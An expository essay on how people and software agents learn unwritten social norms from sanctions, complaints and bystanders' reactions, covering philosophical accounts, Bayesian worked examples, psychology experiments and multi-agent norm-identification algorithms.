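# Learning what is forbidden from sanctions, complaints and observers' reactions

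## What disapproval can show that behaviour alone cannot

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as the rules by which a group marks conduct as required, allowed or forbidden. Most of these rules are unwritten. A newcomer can learn them by asking, reading any signs, or copying what most people do. She can also watch how people respond when somebody breaks a rule. Psychologists have studied how people infer norms from punishment, complaint, correction and visible disapproval. Philosophers have debated how these responses relate to norms, and computer scientists have tried to build robots and software agents that learn from such responses.

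*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) offers a simple case. A traveller in a country she hardly knows walks into a canteen with a place to return trays at the far end of the room and no notice about using it. One diner returns his tray, perhaps because there is a rule, or perhaps because he likes things tidy. Another leaves her tray on the table, which makes a rule look less likely. Then a man walks up to her and loudly tells her off. The traveller has seen one tray returned and one left behind, but the rebuke gives her a much better idea of what is expected. Tan and Ong presented a similar scene to online participants in the United States, whose belief in a tray-returning norm fell after the violation and rose again after the rebuke.

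### Two meanings of "norm", and what counts as a sanction

How many people do something and whether others scold them for it are evidence of different kinds of norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people in a group do, from the injunctive norm, which is what its members approve or disapprove of, and so require, permit or forbid. They add that people easily confuse the two because what a group approves of is often also what its members typically do. That overlap is why copying the majority works as well as it does, and also why a learner that only copies, whether a person or a machine, will not notice when copying has gone wrong.

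A sanction is a response that penalises someone, or expresses disapproval of them, for what they did. Sanctions range from a frown to a fine. A complaint puts the disapproval into words, and may go to the offender or to somebody with power over the offender, such as the canteen manager. A correction adds what the offender should have done instead ("trays go over there"). A bystander's reaction is whatever a third party visibly does in response to the act. It may not be a sanction, since people also wince when they are startled. People can express disapproval even when the offender is absent. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of remarking to a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister presumably never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how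 prime ministers ought to behave.

Retaliation is one of several other responses that look like sanctions. A diner with soup on his coat may shout at the person who spilled it just to get even. Leibo and colleagues set aside tit-for-tat between partners who know each other and remember their past dealings. They use "norm" only for standards that apply between strangers who may never meet again. An onlooker learns little about norms from the shout if the diner would have kept quiet about soup on a stranger's coat.

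Warnings of danger can use the same words as reproof, as in "you shouldn't touch that plate, it's hot". Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, calls this a prudential "ought". It describes how people can get something they already want, such as avoiding a burn, and imposes no obligation.

The man in the canteen may just have a private dislike of clutter. Even real disapproval can come without a demand. In a review of *Explaining Norms*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus (2014) remarks that he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold fans of sushi accountable for it. These distinctions are harder to draw in practice, because a driver who hoots at a car on the wrong side of the road may be frightened, indignant and trying to help at once.

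### The argument from disapproval

The case for learning from disapproval starts from the premise that an act can be rare because the group forbids it, but also because it is pointless or its drawbacks are too great. This premise is hard to deny. Bicchieri notes that where a prohibition is in force, we usually do not see the forbidden act, and from its absence alone we cannot tell whether a prohibition or something else keeps people from it. On a typical street, for example, hardly anyone stares at passers-by or walks backwards. "Do not stare" is one of her examples of an unwritten rule, but there is no rule about walking backwards; people just have no reason to do it. Hardly anyone gives part of their liver to a stranger either. Nobody forbids it, and the obvious reason it is rare is the risk of complications and death.

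Behaviour alone also cannot show whether people disapprove of a common act. On many roads plenty of drivers exceed the speed limit, and plenty of people, including some of those drivers, think that others should not. In a study of littering, Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital's parking garage and find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters alternated between littering the floor and clearing it every two hours. In the littered garage 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. The figure rose to 54% when drivers in the littered garage had just seen a confederate drop a handbill. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a psychology teaching text, describes a later replication that again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering.

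So a learner that counted handbills in the littered garage would have concluded that littering was accepted there. Cialdini and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that the norm against littering is strong and widely held. They did not record whether anyone in the garage objected, so the experiment shows that counting can fail, but not whether disapproval would have corrected the learner.

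People's reactions to an act can show why it is rare only if different causes of rarity lead to different reactions. If the group forbids the act, people reproach the offender, so someone who stares at strangers can expect to hear "what are you looking at?" If the act is pointless, people are puzzled or pay no attention, and someone who walks backwards gets a curious glance. If the act involves hardship or risk, people may worry about the person who does it, or admire them, as they tend to admire liver donors.

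This generalisation about people has exceptions. Some violations bring no response, and surprise can look much like disapproval, so the person walking backward may get a similar glance to the person staring. But the argument only requires reproach to be more likely when the group forbids an act than when it does not, which is plausible for most acts.

Imagine two canteens where nine in ten diners return their trays. In one, the return hatch is beside the exit, so returning a tray is no trouble. In the other, the hatch is at the far end, and people think it rude to leave a tray behind. A learner could count trays for a year and get 90% in both rooms. But a diner who leaves a tray is more likely to be scolded in the room with the distant hatch, so even one scolding is some evidence that the learner is in that room. Probability theory can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

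How often people do something is still some evidence of whether they approve of it, because approval and common practice tend to go together. There are also ways to learn what behaviour alone does not show without observing disapproval. Bicchieri advises finding out what people believe and expect, and one can often do that by asking them.

Observers can learn from responses to violations only if someone breaks a rule. In a canteen where everybody obeys, nobody scolds anybody, and the newcomer may learn nothing until she leaves her own tray behind. Bicchieri says that visitors to foreign countries also learn uncodified prohibitions by trial and error. She reports a more extreme case from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so put them in debt, and they hunted alone and in secret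 to avoid having to share. A norm of reciprocity shaped much of what they did, but they took care never to be in a position to keep it or break it. Their secrecy was therefore a better clue to the norm than sanctions, which an observer would rarely have seen.

### Habits and rules

The best-known support for the premise about responses comes from legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart asked what distinguishes a social rule from a shared habit. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) quotes his examples of habits. The members of a group may all drink tea at breakfast, or go to the cinema every week, without any rule that they must. Chess players, by contrast, all move the queen in the same way but also have views about how everyone ought to move it, and they make those views known when somebody moves it wrongly.

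Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, finds three differences between rules and habits in Hart's account. Members of a group criticise deviations from a rule but not from a habit. They regard this criticism as legitimate. They also treat the pattern of behaviour as a common standard, whereas people who share a habit may not know they have it.

Anyone can scold, and a learner could easily miss whether the criticism is legitimate. Shapiro suggests that a group signals its acceptance of criticism, at least in part, by not criticising the critics. A newcomer therefore has reason to keep watching after the rebuke. If the diner blushes and goes back for her tray, the person with most reason to object has accepted the criticism. If the rest of the room turns on the man who scolded her, the traveller may have discovered a norm about shouting at strangers without learning whether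 diners must return their trays.

On Hart's account, however, a social rule exists only if most members of the group also conform to it. If most drivers on a road exceed the legal limit, there is no social rule against exceeding it, however much people complain, although those drivers may well share a rule against going much faster. Southwood and Eriksson drop the requirement of conformity. They hold that a norm is a principle that a group accepts, and that a group can accept a principle whether or not its members follow it.

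### Are sanctions the norm itself, or evidence of it?

Hart was also arguing against a tradition, founded by John Austin, that put sanctions at the centre of law and treated legal rules as threats. Shapiro reports that one of Hart's complaints was that such theories leave out the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what is required if somebody tells him what it is. The traveller in the canteen is in the same position. She wants to know what to do with her tray, not to escape a scolding, so she treats somebody else's scolding as information.

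Information about what, though? Here theorists disagree, and the disagreement matters to anyone who builds a learner.

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tie norms most closely to sanctions. In their theory, a behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" means that people repeat the pattern because of precedent, and "generic" means that it holds across a large group of people, mostly strangers. One person's outburst is therefore not enough to make a norm. A learner that could predict what people in general would sanction, and in which situations, would know all there is to know about the norm. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that newcomers adopt a population's norms by observing its sanctions.

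In *Explaining Norms* (2013), which Gaus quotes, Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood say that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant proportion know this about one another. These attitudes include beliefs about what one must do, expectations of other people, and dispositions to feel resentment or guilt. Sanctions express these attitudes but are not part of what makes the principle a norm.

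In their test case, the members of an imaginary group all think that one should not urinate in public pools, know that the others think so too, and feel guilty about doing it. They all do it anyway, each believing that the others don't. Brennan and his co-authors say that this group has a norm. If they are right, even a perfect count of behaviour would lead a learner to conclude wrongly that there is no norm. Watching for sanctions would not help much either, because nobody gets caught. The learner would have to ask people or notice their guilt.

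Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm when enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that they may be sanctioned if they don't, but for others the expectation is enough. She says that groups might not enforce their social norms at all.

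On her view, the learner must also estimate what people believe about each other. The frequency of a behaviour becomes relevant again, because people form beliefs about what others do largely by watching them. People can also be wrong about each other. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil and do not think others ought to wear one, but who each take the general conformity as a sign that the others are devout and expect the same of them. A learner that inferred approval directly from behaviour would make the same mistake.

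In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) take an intermediate position, arguing that a norm comes into being once enough members have conveyed to enough other members that they want the behaviour to be obligatory. On the escalators of the London Underground, where people stand on the right, locals tut at a person who blocks the left, say "excuse me!" in a certain tone, or stand uncomfortably close. These small sanctions help to create and maintain the norm. They do so by expressing support for it, which a nod at a neighbourhood meeting can also do. A learner that accepts this account should count all expressions of support that reach other members, not only sanctions.

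All these theorists could often advise a learner to pay attention to rebukes, but they would disagree about what the learner should conclude if students and professors both left their trays and the canteen staff scolded only the students. If the norm is the pattern of sanctioning, it binds only students. For Brennan and his co-authors, it depends on what people think about the professors' trays. If everyone disapproves of them but nobody dares to say so, the norm covers professors too, and the scoldings are an unrepresentative sample of what it forbids. Bicchieri would want to know whether professors believe that others expect them to clear up.

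This seems to be a real problem with identifying norms with sanctions. A learner that did so would reproduce the staff's partiality and have no grounds for calling it partiality. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they count gossip as sanctioning, so if people mutter about the professors after they have gone, the muttering is part of the pattern. That helps, but it also makes the pattern far harder to observe, because the learner would have to infer what people mutter in private, which is not much easier than inferring what they think.

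Gaus doubts that the dispute should be settled by how English speakers use the word "norm", and would rather judge an account by what it explains. That seems the right attitude for a learner. If the learner wants to find out what a group approves and disapproves of, which is what Cialdini and colleagues mean by an injunctive norm, then a rebuke is evidence that can mislead.

### What one rebuke leaves open

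The traveller who has just watched a man scold a diner over a tray still does not know four things. The first is whether there is a norm at all, since the man may be a crank. The second is which act the norm covers, if there is one. It might be leaving a tray anywhere, on a shared table, or during the lunchtime rush. The third is what the man wanted. Tan and Ong's model gives the person who rebukes a desire of their own to see the tray returned, which could produce the rebuke even without a norm. The fourth is which violations go unsanctioned. Forty other trays may have been left on the tables that week without a word from anyone, and she does not know whether anyone was there to see them.

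She also has to settle these questions together. If she decides that the man only wanted the table for himself, his rebuke is much weaker evidence of a norm. If she decides that the norm applies only during the lunchtime rush, an abandoned tray that nobody minds at four in the afternoon no longer counts against it.

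## How one rebuke changes the estimate that a norm exists

Suppose the traveller in the canteen has just seen a diner leave her tray on the table, and thinks it as likely as not that the canteen has a norm against this. Her prior, the probability she gives to the norm before her next observation, is therefore 0.5. She also roughly estimates that if there is a norm, somebody rebukes the offender 30% of the time. If there is none, somebody still does so 5% of the time, out of bad temper or a dislike of clutter. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of a rebuke with and without the norm. All three numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

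Suppose there are 2,000 such canteens, 1,000 with the norm and 1,000 without, and one abandoned tray in each. The canteens with the norm produce 300 rebukes and the others produce 50. If the traveller hears a rebuke, she is in one of those 350 canteens, and 300 of them have the norm. Her posterior, the probability she should give to the norm after the observation, is 300/350, or about 0.86. If nobody says anything, she is in one of the other 1,650 canteens, 700 of which have the norm, so her posterior falls to about 0.42.

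Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(norm | rebuke) = P(rebuke | norm) × P(norm) ÷ [P(rebuke | norm) × P(norm) + P(rebuke | no norm) × P(no norm)]

With the traveller's numbers, that is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.025), which again comes to about 0.86.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the norm exists after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. For a rebuke the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6, so even odds become six to one. For a silence it is 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, so even odds become about 0.74 to one. One rebuke changes the traveller's estimate much more than one silence does, although the effect of many silences can add up.

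The effect of a rebuke depends on the ratio between the rebuke rates with and without a norm, not on how often people scold overall. Suppose people in both kinds of canteen rebuked offenders a tenth as often, 3% of the time with a norm and 0.5% without. A rebuke would still multiply the odds by six and raise the traveller's estimate to 0.86. But silence would leave her at 0.49, almost where she started, because people this reserved would probably keep quiet either way. If people scolded 30% of the time whether or not there was a norm, a rebuke would not change her estimate.

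The estimate after a rebuke also depends on the prior. A traveller who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.4 after the same rebuke, and one who began at 0.9 would reach 0.98.

The abandoned tray is evidence against the norm, since people leave trays less often where a norm forbids it. Suppose 10% of diners leave them where the norm exists and 50% where it does not. A traveller who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the norm exists should lower it to 0.17 after seeing one tray left behind. If she then hears a rebuke, she should raise it to 0.55, whereas a learner that only counted trays would stay at 0.17.

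### Separating a shared norm from a private wish

The figures of 30% and 5% combine all the reasons someone might speak up. Tan and Ong separate these reasons. Their model has an actor, who may or may not return the tray, and a judge, who sees what the actor does and may respond. The actor either wants to return the tray or does not, and the judge either wants it returned or does not. The judge's desire does not depend on what the actor did. A norm either exists or does not, and it is the same for both people.

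This difference lets an observer tell norms and desires apart. Suppose that one diner in ten hates abandoned trays, with or without a norm. Where there is no norm, tray-haters speak up half the time and nobody else ever does, which gives the 5%. Where there is a norm, tray-haters speak up three-quarters of the time and everybody else a quarter of the time, which gives the 30%. When the traveller hears one man scold a diner, her estimate of the probability of a norm should rise from 0.5 to 0.86, and her estimate of the probability that this man is a tray-hater should rise from 0.1 to 0.36.

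Then somebody else leaves a tray. If the same man scolds this person too, the probability of a norm falls slightly, to 0.82, because it now looks more likely that he just hates abandoned trays. If a different diner does the scolding, the probability rises to 0.97, because one norm would explain both rebukes, whereas without a norm the traveller would have to have met two people with the same dislike by chance.

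Tan and Ong considered three versions of the model, drawn as causal graphs with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the fully connected graph, a norm affects both what people want and what they do, and their desires also affect what they do. People may come to want what the norm requires, but the norm also affects their actions directly, for instance because they expect others to think badly of them if they break it. In the joint effect graph, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms do not affect desires. Tan and Ong compare this to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. The sums about tray-haters follow this graph, since they use the same proportion of tray-haters with and without a norm. In the desire mediation graph, a norm can change what people do only by changing what they want, which is close to Hume's view that only desires move us to act.

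The graphs are hypotheses about how ordinary people reason. Tan and Ong do not claim that any of them is the correct philosophical account of norms.

### Testing the model on 200 people

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Every participant read two illustrated stories. One is about something people should do. Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The other story is about something people should not do. Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy, also unnoticed, can ask Avery to pick it up.

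For each story, Tan and Ong assigned participants at random to one of five conditions, which differed in the questions they asked:

- how likely it was that the norm existed and that each character had the relevant desire, and how likely the desires would be with and without the norm
- how likely each action was, given what the character wanted
- how likely each action was, given that the norm did or did not exist
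- how likely each action was, given both
- how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did.

Tan and Ong took the numbers for the models from the answers in the first four conditions. They then used the models to predict the answers in the fifth, which came from other participants. This is a fair test because nobody adjusted the models to fit those answers.

Belief in the littering norm fell and recovered in the same way as belief in the tray norm. In both stories, belief recovered if the judge made a request, even without shouting, but not if the judge said nothing.

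Tan and Ong compared the models by correlating each one's predictions with participants' average judgments, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match. They also tested two simplified models, one with desires but no norm and one with a norm but no desires.

| Model | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
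| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, which has the highest average across the two stories. They also have more direct evidence for it. Participants thought people would be more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of returning trays, which contradicts the joint effect graph. They also thought a norm would make people more likely to return trays whether or not they wanted to, which contradicts desire mediation.

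Desire mediation gets the littering story wrong. An observer who assumes that norms affect actions only through desires will attribute Avery's littering to a desire to drop the paper, and so will not lower their belief in the norm enough. On the fully connected graph, a norm would also have held Avery back directly, so the littering is stronger evidence against the norm. Participants' judgments were closer to the fully connected graph's predictions.

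The tray story gives Tan and Ong's model much less support. The fully connected model came behind both its rivals, and the model with no norm did just as well. Tan and Ong call these results hard to interpret and suggest that participants differed too much in how they thought about norms. The fifth condition also yields only about eight averages per story, so the gap between correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 could easily be chance. Half of those averages concern desires, so a model can score well without getting the norm right. The change in participants' belief in the norm is better evidence for norm inference than any of the correlations, because the desire-only model cannot explain it.

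Another weakness is that participants already knew the norms, and many were certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act. This made a fall in their belief easy to detect and a rise hard to detect. Some may also have been recalling what they knew about litter rather than learning from Darcy. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so alien that participants have no idea what to expect. *What people learn from punishment* describes a study that partly did this by setting its scenarios in unfamiliar societies and varying what participants believed beforehand, though it focuses mainly on the punisher's motives.

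The experiment's most serious weakness is that each story has only one judge, who responds once. Tan and Ong's central claim is that people treat norms as shared, and they show that participants combined evidence from two people in different roles. But the claim also implies that scoldings from two people should be more convincing than two scoldings from one person, as in the example of the tray-haters, and the experiment could not test that. It also doesn't show that people draw these inferences unprompted, because the questions asked participants to consider whether a norm existed.

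### Copying the punisher instead

An onlooker might also learn from a rebuke without forming any belief about a norm, and just become more likely to scold people herself. FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps (2018), in *Learning moral values*, studied this possibility with a game in which participants received unfair splits of money from another player and chose how to respond. Participants who learned that someone else wanted to punish unfair splits became more punitive themselves. When the other person's preferences were random, how much participants punished changed little.

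They explored an explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have turned out well. In a simple version, the learner keeps a score for each possible response to each kind of split. Suppose "reject" has a score of 0.5 for a split that gives the other player 90 cents and the learner 10. The learner rejects the split and finds that the person she is learning from would have wanted this, which counts as a reward of 1. The difference between the reward and the score, here 0.5, is the prediction error. She adds a fixed fraction of this error to the score, without considering why that person wanted to punish. If the fraction is 0.3, the score rises to 0.65, and after another such success to about 0.76.

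FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, argue that reinforcement probably governs how people learn moral norms in general. A child who wears the wrong outfit to school may be mocked, and the mockery teaches her what to wear. However, much of the brain research they cite is about how people learn whether a particular partner is generous or trustworthy, which is different from learning what a group forbids.

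The two accounts make different predictions when the onlooker learns more about the punisher. Suppose the traveller finds out that the man who scolded the diner owns the canteen and has to clear the tables himself. If she had inferred a norm from his rebuke, she should now be less confident of it, but if reinforcement had only made her more willing to scold, the discovery would give her no reason to stop. Both kinds of learning can also occur together. Tan and Ong asked people what they believed about norms, whereas FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps observed how people punished, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

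### Which kind of learning fits better?

A later study, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), used the Ultimatum Game to compare a reinforcement account with one in which people infer what the punisher cares about. In the game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the split, both get nothing. People often reject splits that leave them with much less than the proposer, but they rarely reject splits that unfairly favour them, since they would have to give up a large share.

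In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States began by responding to offers as receivers. They then made decisions on behalf of another receiver, the "Teacher", and after each one they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Half had a Teacher who usually rejected offers that gave the Teacher too little, and the other half had one who usually rejected offers that gave too much as well. Finally, they played for themselves again. Rejections of offers that gave them 90 cents of a dollar rose by 15 percentage points more among those whose Teacher had also rejected getting too much. These participants also came to rate such offers as less fair than the others did.

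Zhang and colleagues fitted seven models to the choices that participants made for the Teacher. Four were reinforcement learners, of which three learned about each kind of offer separately and one could apply what it learned to similar offers. Two models involved no learning. The last, preference inference, described the Teacher by two quantities, "envy" at getting less than the proposer and "guilt" at getting more, and revised its estimates of both after each piece of feedback.

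Preference inference performed best. The plain reinforcement models performed worse than even the model in which people had fixed views about inequality and learned nothing.

In the second experiment, participants got no feedback about the most extreme offers. Plain reinforcement models predict they would learn nothing about these offers, but preference inference predicts they would. Someone whose guilt makes them give up 70 cents because the proposer gets only 30 should also give up 90 cents when the proposer gets 10, because the gap between the two players doubles, from 40 cents to 80, while the sum at stake rises by less than a third. While deciding for the second Teacher, participants increasingly rejected the extreme offers. When they later played for themselves, the change in their rejection rate for those offers was 12 percentage points higher than in the other group.

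This is good evidence against the simplest reinforcement account, but weaker evidence that people model the Teacher's mind. In a published review of Zhang and colleagues' eLife article, one reviewer cited Little Albert, the child whom behaviourists taught to fear rats and who then feared rabbits too. He didn't need a theory of animals for that, only a sense that rabbits are like rats. The reinforcement model that generalises to similar offers works in much the same way, and in both experiments it fit participants' choices slightly better than the preference-inference model did. It ranked lower because it has five adjustable parameters per participant instead of four, and the comparison penalises extra parameters. Simplicity is a reasonable ground for preferring a model, but it doesn't settle whether people model the Teacher's mind.

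The same reviewer noticed that preference inference makes an odd prediction. If the Teacher rejects a certain offer 75% of the time and a participant begins by rejecting it more than half the time, the model predicts that the participant will drift down towards 50%, away from the Teacher. The reviewer suggested a Bayesian model instead, in which the learner would spread their belief over many possible values of envy and guilt. Such a model would bring this research closer to Tan and Ong's, although their participants were reasoning about a different question.

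There is also some doubt about how much the second Teacher taught anyone, because neither experiment included a group with no Teacher. In the second experiment, about half of the 12-point difference came from people with the other Teacher, who became less willing to reject offers that favoured them. They may have learned that taking the money was fine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for stricter controls, and eLife's editors rated the evidence for the main claims "incomplete".

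Even if preference inference is right, it infers only one person's preferences. In Tan and Ong's terms, it estimates the judge's desire and leaves out the norm. Participants later applied the Teacher's standard to their own money, with other proposers, and their ratings of fairness shifted too. They might have come to believe in a norm of equal division, but they might equally have adopted the Teacher's tastes, as someone can pick up a friend's dislike of a restaurant without thinking that anyone is obliged to avoid it.

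Zhang and colleagues propose varying the number of Teachers, which would help to distinguish norm inference from simple reinforcement learning. If people infer norms, five Teachers who each reject one unfair offer should persuade them more than one Teacher who rejects five. A simple reinforcement learner would respond the same way to both. However, a greater effect from five Teachers could also be due to conformity. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall found in five experiments with 399 people that each additional person who wanted to punish made participants more punitive, according to Neuroscience News' *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments*. Researchers would therefore have to ask participants whether they thought a rule existed, as well as count how often they punished.

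## Which act was sanctioned, and how far the rule reaches

Participants in Tan and Ong's experiment knew what the rebuke was about because the judge asked the diner to return the tray. Onlookers often have less information. Suppose a man in a park eats a sandwich, drops the wrapper and walks off across the grass, and a woman shakes her head at him. An onlooker from abroad can tell that she disapproves of something, but it could be eating there, dropping the wrapper, walking on the grass, or something he didn't do, such as greeting her. Working out what triggered a sanction is the attribution problem. An onlooker who settles on the wrapper still has to work out the scope of the norm, for example whether it covers apple cores, or the car park outside.

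### Searching the acts before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, designed a procedure for solving the attribution problem and tried it on software agents in a simulated park. They assume that an agent can already recognise yells and disapproving shakes of the head as sanctions, though they admit that recognising sanctions is difficult. After seeing a sanction, the agent records the offender's last few acts as a "window". Once it has several windows, it looks for acts and sequences of acts that appear in many of them, using association-rule mining, a technique that can reveal, for instance, that shoppers who buy nappies often buy beer too. The frequent sequences are its candidate norms. Finally, it asks another agent whether a candidate is a norm.

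Savarimuthu and colleagues illustrate the search with ten windows of three acts each. Eating and littering appear in all ten, and moving appears in four. If the agent keeps only acts that appear in at least half the windows, it discards moving. It then tries pairs made from eating and littering, including pairs that repeat an act, since a group might tolerate one piece of litter but punish a second. Eating followed directly by littering appears in all ten windows, and littering followed directly by eating appears in five, so both pairs also become candidates. The pairs that repeat an act are too rare to keep.

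Because the agent only examines what happened before sanctions, it links eating to them as strongly as littering. Suppose it had also recorded twenty visitors who ate and then used a bin, with no reaction from anyone. Sanctions would then have followed eating in ten cases out of thirty and littering in ten out of ten, and the agent could have dropped eating from its list.

Savarimuthu and colleagues leave this to the last step, verification. The agent might ask a neighbour whether eating is forbidden in the park, hear that it isn't, and consider littering instead. They argue against asking for all the norms at the start because the neighbour might recite a long list, most of it irrelevant, or might lie. An agent that already has candidate norms can ask a precise question, although the neighbour can still lie.

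In one of their simulations, 46 of the 100 agents littered and four punished littering. When a sequence had to appear in only 25% of windows to count, one agent ended up with seven candidates. When it had to appear in all of them, the agent had three, still including eating. It took 91 rounds for all the agents to identify the norm if they could verify candidates only with a punisher. Letting them ask anyone who already knew it cut this to seven rounds, so the faster learning came from word of mouth rather than from better inference from the sanctions.

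The simulation also does not test whether a shared norm lies behind the sanctions. The four punishers act on a personal standard, and no one else has to disapprove of litter. If an agent asks a punisher whether littering is forbidden, the punisher says yes, even if the other 99 agents don't mind it. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn what the punishers punish, which may not be what the group disapproves of.

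The window works poorly when sanctions are delayed. A speeding ticket may arrive two days after the offence, and a window long enough to include the offence would also include the hundreds of other things the driver has done since. Savarimuthu and colleagues accept that their method only suits visible, prompt sanctions, but they believe most sanctions for breaking social norms are of this kind.

### When the offence is an omission

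A customer in a restaurant orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter shouts after him because he didn't tip. The offence is an omission, so a learner that searched the customer's actions before the shout for a forbidden one might conclude that customers must not pay and leave. Listing what he didn't do wouldn't identify the offence either, because he also didn't stack his plates, shake hands with the cook or do countless other things.

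The learner can shorten this list by looking at customers who were not scolded. It first finds what the scolded customers have in common, for example that they paid and then left. It then looks among the other customers for longer sequences that contain the same acts and something extra. If they paid, tipped and left, tipping is the candidate obligation. Unlike the search for prohibitions, this comparison requires a record of the occasions when nobody objected.

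The comparison can still produce more than one candidate. If everyone who tips also thanks the waiter, the learner cannot tell which the waiter expects until it sees a customer do one without the other. Savarimuthu and colleagues add that a learner looking for both obligations and prohibitions should identify the obligations first. Otherwise it may mistake the innocent acts around an omission for prohibited ones.

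### Learning from compliance as well as violations

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, a two-page abstract from 2015, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that methods that rely on violations fail where people usually comply. Methods that rely on compliance fail where people usually break the rules. The full paper, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), sets out a method that uses both kinds of behaviour.

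In their model, agents travel through an abstract network of places, like museum visitors walking from room to room. A candidate norm may require visitors to enter a certain room at some point, or forbid them ever to enter it. It may require or forbid them to go straight from one room to another. Or, once they have been in a certain room, it may require or forbid them to enter another one at any later time. The learner lists every norm of these six types. For each one, it tracks the odds that the norm exists versus there being no norms at all, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every journey it sees.

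In the experiments, somebody noticed a violation with 99% probability and, having noticed it, sanctioned it with 99% probability. Every step also carried a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to any norm. If a visitor takes a step that a candidate norm forbids and a guard shouts at once, the odds that the norm is in force rise 98-fold. If nobody shouts, they fall to a fiftieth of their previous value. A shout after a step that the norm allows leaves the odds unchanged, because the shout is equally likely with and without the norm.

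This makes attribution easy. If the guard shouts when the visitor enters the fifth room, a candidate norm against entering the fifth room gains support, and one against entering the third room loses support because nobody shouted there. This works only because Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction comes immediately after the violation. If the guard needed two more rooms to catch up with the visitor, the method would link the shout to the wrong room. High sanctioning rates also help. If people sanctioned only 5% of violations, silence would be only weak evidence against a norm, as with the reserved diners in the canteen.

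The learner also gets evidence from the route each visitor takes. Suppose there are four equally good routes to the café and a candidate norm forbids one of them. Without the norm, a visitor takes each route a quarter of the time. If the norm exists and 99% of visitors obey it, a visitor takes each of the three permitted routes about a third of the time. Each visitor who takes a permitted route therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.33. Ten such visitors multiply the odds by about 17, even though nobody has broken a rule and no guard has spoken. One visitor who takes the forbidden route divides the odds by 100.

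So avoidance can be evidence of a prohibition, but only if the learner knows where visitors are going and how attractive the alternatives are. If visitors avoid the fourth route because the floor is wet, the learner will see the same journeys as if the route were forbidden, and infer a norm that doesn't exist. Cranefield and colleagues treat all routes as equally attractive and suggest that future work give less attractive routes less weight. A learner that doesn't know how attractive the routes are still needs sanctions to tell whether visitors avoid one because it is forbidden or for some other reason.

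They tested the method on a random network of 35 places and compared it with two older methods. Savarimuthu and colleagues' method mines sanctions, while Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi's infers norms from the places that agents always visit or always avoid. After observing 20 journeys, each learner planned journeys of its own. Precision is the percentage of these plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of all permitted plans that the learner would use.

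| Chance of violation | Bayesian: precision, recall | Sanction mining: precision, recall | Always or never visited: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65, 96 | 45, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 30% | 67, 85 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 60% | 62, 81 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 100% | 57, 74 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Bayesian learner is clearly ahead, but about a third of its own plans still broke a norm. Where violations were rare, its precision was already 63% after a single journey and did not improve much with experience. It mainly learned there how much it was allowed to do, as its recall rose from 43% to 96%.

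Sanction mining did badly everywhere, but it did best where violations were rarest, which does not fit the complaint that it fails where people mostly comply. Cranefield and colleagues explain that the older methods infer norms too readily and so rule out permitted journeys. After 20 journeys, sanction mining had inferred about 17 norms when violations were frequent and about eight when they were rare. It would presumably have done better if it could have asked other agents about its candidate norms, but Cranefield and colleagues do not mention this step in the comparison. They acknowledge that all the norms in the test were of types that their own method looks for.

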